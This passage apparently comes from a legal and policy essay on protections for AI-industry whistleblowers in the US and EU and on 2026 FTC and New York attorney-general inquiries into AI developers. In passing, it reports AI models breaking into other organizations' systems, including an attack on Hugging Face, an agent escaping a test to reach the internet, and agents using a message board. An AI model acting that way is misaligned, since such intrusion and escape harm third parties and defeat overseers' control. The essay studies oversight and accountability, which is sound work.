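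An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. The bill does not mention equity, so a researcher who lost $3 million in unvested shares would have to persuade the department or a court to count the shares as lost pay or damages. The bill also offers no rewards.

Employees could not sign away any of these rights. A severance agreement like OpenAI's could not stop someone from using the law, and an employer could not force them into private arbitration, where a paid arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Luskin criticizes SB 53 for allowing arbitration. California may have had little choice, because federal law generally overrides state bans on arbitration agreements, but Congress can make an exception.

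Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500, so AI employees can't use any of these rights yet.

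### Answering a regulator's questions

All of these laws are written for whistleblowers, who have something bad to report, but a regulator who interviewed staff every month would mostly hear about ordinary work.

Suppose an official asks an engineer how long the company usually tests a model, and the engineer truthfully says about three weeks. The company is annoyed, perhaps because it has told investors that testing takes two months, and gives the engineer a bad review. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public inquiry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation. The federal bill would protect people who assist an investigation, but only one related to a security lapse, a violation or a danger. The engineer believed they were describing a normal schedule, so they might have no protection under either.

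A law that set up regular interviews would need to protect any employee who took part and answered honestly, even one who had no wrongdoing to report. Otherwise employees with the most serious accusations would have the best protection, and everyone else would have a reason to say as little as possible.

### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects anyone, including contractors, from liability under federal or state trade-secret law for confidentially giving a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A company that leaves a notice of this immunity out of a worker's confidentiality agreement can't collect extra damages or attorney's fees if it later sues that worker under the act.

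The trade-secret immunity covers reports of a "violation of the law", which may leave some AI staff unprotected. In California, an engineer who hands over test results to show that a company broke its framework should have immunity. If the results show only that a legal model is dangerous, the immunity may not apply. The federal bill might not solve this, because it protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure and doesn't amend the trade-secret law. Congress could fix the problem by extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

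The immunity also doesn't stop a company from firing an employee for disclosing. An employee can often avoid the problem by telling the regulator what a document is called and who has it. The regulator can then demand it from the company.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2, 2026. According to Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*, the directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but people can report directly to the authorities instead.

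The directive's burden of proof is the most favorable to whistleblowers of the three. Once people show that they made a report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal, a court presumes that the employer retaliated unless the employer proves otherwise. The remedies depend on each country's law, but must include full compensation. As in the federal bill, nobody can waive these rights in a contract. The directive also treats revealing a trade secret as lawful if the person had reasonable grounds to think it necessary to expose a breach. In some circumstances it protects people who go to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on their report in time.

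Like most whistleblower laws, the directive covers breaches rather than dangers, but it defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if the conduct is not strictly unlawful. The AI Act also requires more than American law does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Much conduct that is unwise but lawful in the United States may therefore be a breach in the EU.

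The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, opened a reporting tool at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Anyone professionally connected to a developer of general-purpose models can use it, including contractors and board members. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Anonymous tips are usually hard to follow up, and the inbox solves much of that problem. A similar inbox would have let the nuclear regulator ask for details of the vague anonymous complaint about Quad Cities.

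For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not protect people who used it if their employer found out, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned. The AI Office also could not enforce the rules until August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The separate complaints tool for the general public is not anonymous and doesn't cover developers' duties for general-purpose models.

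The whistleblower protection seems to have started on schedule, but the EU delayed other parts of the AI Act. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that a July 2026 regulation postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, someone who works on hiring software can't report a breach of them.

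The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly covers dangers that break no rule. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code's examples of a healthy attitude to risk include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year, not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks from the company's models, and having anonymous survey results that show staff feel comfortable raising concerns. None of these is strictly required, and a worker who lost their job could not sue under the code, but the code gives the AI Office a reason to ask a company for its survey results.

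### A contractor and a skipped test

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco hires a freelance biologist for six weeks to find out whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company falls behind schedule, cancels the last test and releases the model. No American law requires that test, and the company did not promise it in its published framework. The biologist tells the California attorney general, and the company ends the contract three weeks early.

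California law depends heavily on two facts, the person's job and what the framework promised:

| Who reports the skipped test | Nothing required the test | The framework promised the test |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | No protection | No protection |
| Covered employee | Protected only with reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger | Protected |
| Other employee | No protection | Protected, except for revealing trade secrets |

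The biologist is in the worst position of anyone in the table. Their best hope is to argue that they were really an employee. In California, a company generally has to prove that a worker is independent, partly by showing that the work is outside its usual business, which would be hard for an AI developer to show about testing AI models. But there are exceptions for some professionals and for contracts between businesses, and the biologist would have to go to court to find out whether the argument works.

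Even if the biologist won that argument, the next row of the table would apply, and the biologist would need reasonable cause to believe that the release created a catastrophic danger. A skipped test isn't enough on its own to show this. The biologist would have a strong case if the model had given useful advice about a pathogen in an earlier test. But if the model had failed every earlier test badly, the company could argue, perhaps correctly, that the last one was a formality.

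Congress hasn't passed the federal bill, but it would cover the biologist as a contractor. It has no threshold of 50 victims, but the danger would still have to be substantial and specific, so the biologist would again need something like the pathogen result. If the contract paid $5,000 a week, the biologist could recover $30,000, double the pay for the three lost weeks, plus legal costs and any other damages. The bill would also ban blacklisting, which could cost a freelancer far more than three weeks' pay but is much harder to prove.

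Under EU law, skipping the test may have been illegal after all, if it left the company without a proper evaluation of a model it sells in Europe. A biologist doing the same work in Dublin could report that as a breach, and any later mistreatment by the company would be presumed to be retaliation. The biologist in San Francisco probably would not have this protection, because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which are unlikely to govern a Californian contract.

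The San Francisco biologist could still use the AI Office's tool, which would have been wiser than calling the attorney general under their own name. To avoid identifying the biologist, the AI Office could ask the company for the dates and results of every test it had planned for the model, not just the canceled one.

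## Executives under oath, staff by invitation: two American inquiries in 2026

Whistleblower laws protect employees who come forward, but they still rely on the employee to start the process. In autumn 2026, two American authorities sought evidence themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI and then testimony from Anthropic's executives. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited anyone working in AI to send her office a confidential complaint. Neither inquiry seems to have produced a public case by late November, so it is too early to compare results. But the legal rules behind both methods are decades old and give a good idea of what each can produce.

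### The FTC's demands

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the agency had opened the investigation in the summer. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the investigation began before July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. If so, the attack can't have been the original reason for the investigation.

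The FTC is looking for "unfair or deceptive" practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A company deceives consumers if, for example, it advertises safeguards it doesn't have. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If an agent escapes from a test, deception would be hard to show because the victims may never have read the developer's promises, so the FTC would probably have to argue that the testing was unfair.

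On October 14, the FTC sent each of the two companies a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Those individuals may include ordinary engineers.

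Neither company responded to Axios when the probe became public. Anthropic later told investors that the probe could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. As of October 1, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

Even if the FTC wins, it may not collect much money, because it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can get an order, often lasting 20 years, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. An order that required outside audits of safety testing might matter more to a frontier developer than any fine.

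### New York's portal

James issued her alert on September 17, nearly four weeks before the FTC's first demands. She invited any worker with inside knowledge to use her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished, and did not name a company or an investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). No company therefore had to answer the alert.

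The office can already sue over poor data security, fraud and hacking, including under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it will only start enforcing New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, on January 1, 2027. An engineer who reported a skipped safety test in September might therefore have described something the office could do nothing about. The alert also left it slightly unclear whether the office wanted such reports. In it, the office asked about "unsafe and illegal conduct", but James asked in her statement for information about technologies "that are violating the law", according to Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*.

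The alert invited more people than the law clearly protects. New York normally expects whistleblowers to tell their employer first. Many staff at frontier developers work in California, where SB 53 probably doesn't protect reports to another state's attorney general. California's older whistleblower law probably does, but only if they report a violation of the law. An engineer who isn't sure the conduct was illegal would be wise to stay anonymous or call a lawyer before reporting it.

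Even if nobody uses the portal, the alert may help preserve evidence. Commentary for companies on Mondaq warned that they might now have to keep relevant documents, because the duty to do so begins when a company reasonably expects an investigation or lawsuit. OpenAI's missing logs from the Hugging Face attack show why preservation matters. The commentary also advised companies to expect more complaints and to train managers not to retaliate.

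On November 17, James announced a unit to enforce AI safety laws and lend technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the unit was still hiring lawyers. The office had asked for highly technical tips two months before it announced a specialist team to assess them, and it doesn't seem to have published how many it received.

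### How the FTC takes testimony

Section 20 of the FTC Act sets out the procedure. A commissioner signs the demand, which must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. The recipient normally has up to 20 days to ask the commission to cancel or narrow it. If the recipient ignores it, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt.

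The witness then attends an "investigational hearing", which is normally private. An officer administers the oath, an FTC investigator asks the questions and a stenographer records the answers. By law, the only other person who may attend is the witness's lawyer. At such a hearing, Matt Wood, the engineer who attended Cruise's briefings with colleagues, would have had to answer without them.

The witness's lawyer can give confidential advice about any question, but can object only on grounds such as legal privilege or the right against self-incrimination. If the witness invokes that right, the government can still compel an answer by granting immunity, which prevents prosecutors from using the answer against the witness. After testifying, the witness can read the transcript and correct it, giving reasons for each change.

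The FTC can also demand testimony from the company itself. The agency lists the topics, and the company chooses people to speak for it. Under the agency's rules, these witnesses must testify to everything "known or reasonably available" to the company, and their testimony binds the company. An on-call engineer at OpenAI could truthfully say they had never heard of the other team's sighting a month earlier, but a witness speaking for OpenAI would have had to ask that team. The company can choose an engineer as its witness if the engineer agrees, but the engineer then speaks for the company.

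Perjury carries up to five years in prison, and so does lying to a federal agency about something material, even without an oath. An engineer who lies to the FTC in a voluntary interview therefore risks about as much as an executive who lies at a hearing. The main difference is that the executive is required to attend.

Neither law does much about answers that are true but misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, and did not mention that he had also had a personal account for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true and the questioner should have pressed him. An executive asked whether a model passed its safety tests could likewise say that it passed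 every test the company ran, without mentioning tests that were canceled. The FTC's lawyer will ask about canceled tests only if they think there might be some, and a tip from the testing team could alert them.

### Whose lawyer is it?

Before anyone from an AI company talks to the FTC, they will probably talk to the company's lawyers. Employees can easily assume that these lawyers are there to protect them.

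The main case is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, learned that a foreign subsidiary had made payments to government officials, and its lawyers questioned staff about the payments. The tax authorities demanded the lawyers' records. The Supreme Court held that the company's right to keep legal advice secret covered conversations with lower-level employees as well as senior managers. The right covers only the conversations, so the government could still ask the same employees what had happened.

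Company lawyers therefore usually begin with an "Upjohn warning". They tell the employee that they represent the company, not the employee, and that only the company can decide whether to reveal the conversation. If an on-call engineer admitted to misreading an alert, the company could easily decide to give the lawyers' notes to the government to show that it was cooperating. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for its internal investigation.

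Senior people get confused about this too. William Ruehle, the chief financial officer of the chipmaker Broadcom, spoke to lawyers who were acting for the company and also represented him in related lawsuits. He said he didn't remember any warning. The company later told the government what he had said, and in 2009 a federal appeals court let prosecutors use his statements because he had known they were meant for the company's outside auditors.

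A badly worded warning can also discourage staff from talking to officials. The engineering company KBR made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be disciplined for discussing the interview without the legal department's permission. The SEC fined KBR $130,000 in 2015, although it knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the statement. A good warning would tell the engineer that they can still give the facts to a regulator.

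The company's lawyer sometimes also represents the employee, if their interests seem to match. The nuclear regulator found that officials can rarely exclude such a lawyer.

### When officials can call an engineer directly

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.2, which the states have adopted in various forms, limits when a government lawyer may phone an engineer at home. A lawyer may not discuss a case with someone they know another lawyer represents in that case, unless that other lawyer agrees or the law or a court allows it.

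When a company has a lawyer, the rule protects only some of its employees. The official comment lists employees who direct or regularly consult that lawyer about the matter, who can commit the company on the matter, or whose own acts or omissions could make the company liable. A government lawyer may generally contact anyone else who does not have their own lawyer, including former employees.

These categories only roughly match rank. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue were not executives, but their decision might be what makes OpenAI liable. The rule could thus put some of the best lower-level witnesses out of reach. New York's highest court made a similar distinction in *Niesig v. Team I* (1990). It let the lawyer for a man injured in a construction accident interview workers who had merely seen the accident, but not those whose conduct could be blamed on the company.

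The comment also says the law may authorize government lawyers to make such contacts while investigating, before they bring a case, which gives officials another reason to talk to staff early. The extent of this authority varies by state. The rule binds lawyers and people acting on their instructions, so it is much less of a concern for a technical inspector with an independent right to interview workers, as at a nuclear plant.

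The rule applies even if the represented person starts the conversation, so an employee can't solve the problem by making the first call. Lawyers in New York who receive a signed complaint from an on-call engineer may have to work out whether they can reply. An SEC rule lets the agency's staff talk directly to an employee who contacts them about a possible violation, without asking the company's lawyer. A regulator that opens a portal for AI staff should have the same rule.

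### Whose words count against the company

In federal court, statements by employees of any rank can be used against their company. Normally, a party can't use a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true. But Federal Rule of Evidence 801 lets a party use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's job and was made while the employee worked there. An on-call engineer's message that an agent had reached the internet could be evidence against OpenAI.

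New York adopted nearly the same rule at the end of 2021. Before that, its courts generally required the employee to have authority to speak for the company, and California's still do. The same message might therefore be admissible in an FTC case in federal court or in a case in New York state court, but face a serious objection in California state court.

The table applies the federal evidence rule and the comment to Model Rule 4.2 to people who might know about an escaped agent, assuming that none has a personal lawyer.

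| Person | Can a government lawyer call without the company's lawyer? | Can the person's statements outside court be used against the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Not normally | Yes |
| On-call engineer who let the test continue | Probably not, unless the law authorizes it | Yes |
| Technician who only heard about it | Yes | Probably not, because it was not part of the job |
| Researcher who has since resigned | Yes | Only those made before leaving |

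The technician and the former researcher could still testify in court about what they saw themselves. Anonymous complaints are much weaker evidence because nobody can show that the writer worked for the company. An office that receives one has to use it to find a document or a named witness.

Even if a court admits an engineer's statement, OpenAI could still argue that the engineer was mistaken. That argument would be much harder to make about an answer from the person OpenAI had chosen to speak for it.

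### Asking executives and asking staff

The FTC's approach suits questions about decisions. An executive can say why Anthropic released a model, who approved the marketing and what the company will change, and the FTC can later use those answers against the company. Lawyers will have prepared the executive thoroughly. This is partly useful, because a witness who has reread the documents remembers more and guesses less, but a well-prepared witness also answers only what is asked.

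The FTC also has to know roughly what it is looking for. Its 50-page demand might miss the OpenAI agents' message board if the team that saw it never recorded it as an incident, but a member of that team could have briefly described it to New York.

An AI worker would have to decide that a problem matters and take the risk of reporting it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, about two weeks after James's alert, probably discouraged workers from doing so. People who complain are also unusual. Frazier (2026) makes this point about consumers in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, and suggests that a hotline should ask for good and neutral experiences as well as bad ones. New York asked AI workers only about unsafe or illegal conduct, so even 500 complaints would not show how common such conduct was.

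New York's attorney general can do more than wait for tips. State law allows subpoenas in investigations of repeated fraud or illegality, so one good complaint could lead to a demand for records and then to testimony. The FTC could also question staff as well as executives. It could choose ten engineers by job from the on-call schedule and compel each of them to testify, so it wouldn't have to rely on volunteers. I think this would probably get more out of staff than the portal would, although each engineer would need a lawyer and would be much less likely to mention something that seemed trivial but turned out to matter.

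### Political pressure

Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the same day the company was pitching its shares, and this seemed to Curi to confirm the warning.

There are other grounds for suspicion. Walker reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which had recently responded to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, according to Curi. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, removing the people most likely to object in public.

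However, the FTC sent OpenAI the same kind of document demand on the same day. Both companies had admitted that their models broke into other organizations' systems, which would interest almost any regulator. In a brief public response to the suspicion, the FTC said that it is looking into harm to consumers and that people at other companies have also received demands for testimony. This response would be more convincing if the FTC had named the other companies or had not named Anthropic. Staff who think an investigation is meant to punish their employer may side with the executives, even if they agree that safety was poor.

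James had political reasons of her own. She is a Democrat who was running for re-election on November 3, as WXXI News' *Voter vigilance key as AI election misinformation gets more realistic* (2026) noted, and she issued her alert less than seven weeks before the vote. In a poll reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. James's stated reason was that developers are responsible for making sure their products are safe. The alert named nobody, so it was a poor way to put pressure on a particular company. She announced the enforcement unit two weeks after the election.

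Courts provide some protection against abuse. In August 2025, a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticized the social network X, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech. Anthropic could try the same argument if it had evidence that the FTC was punishing it for calling for a slowdown. Its case would be harder to win because the FTC could cite the break-ins.
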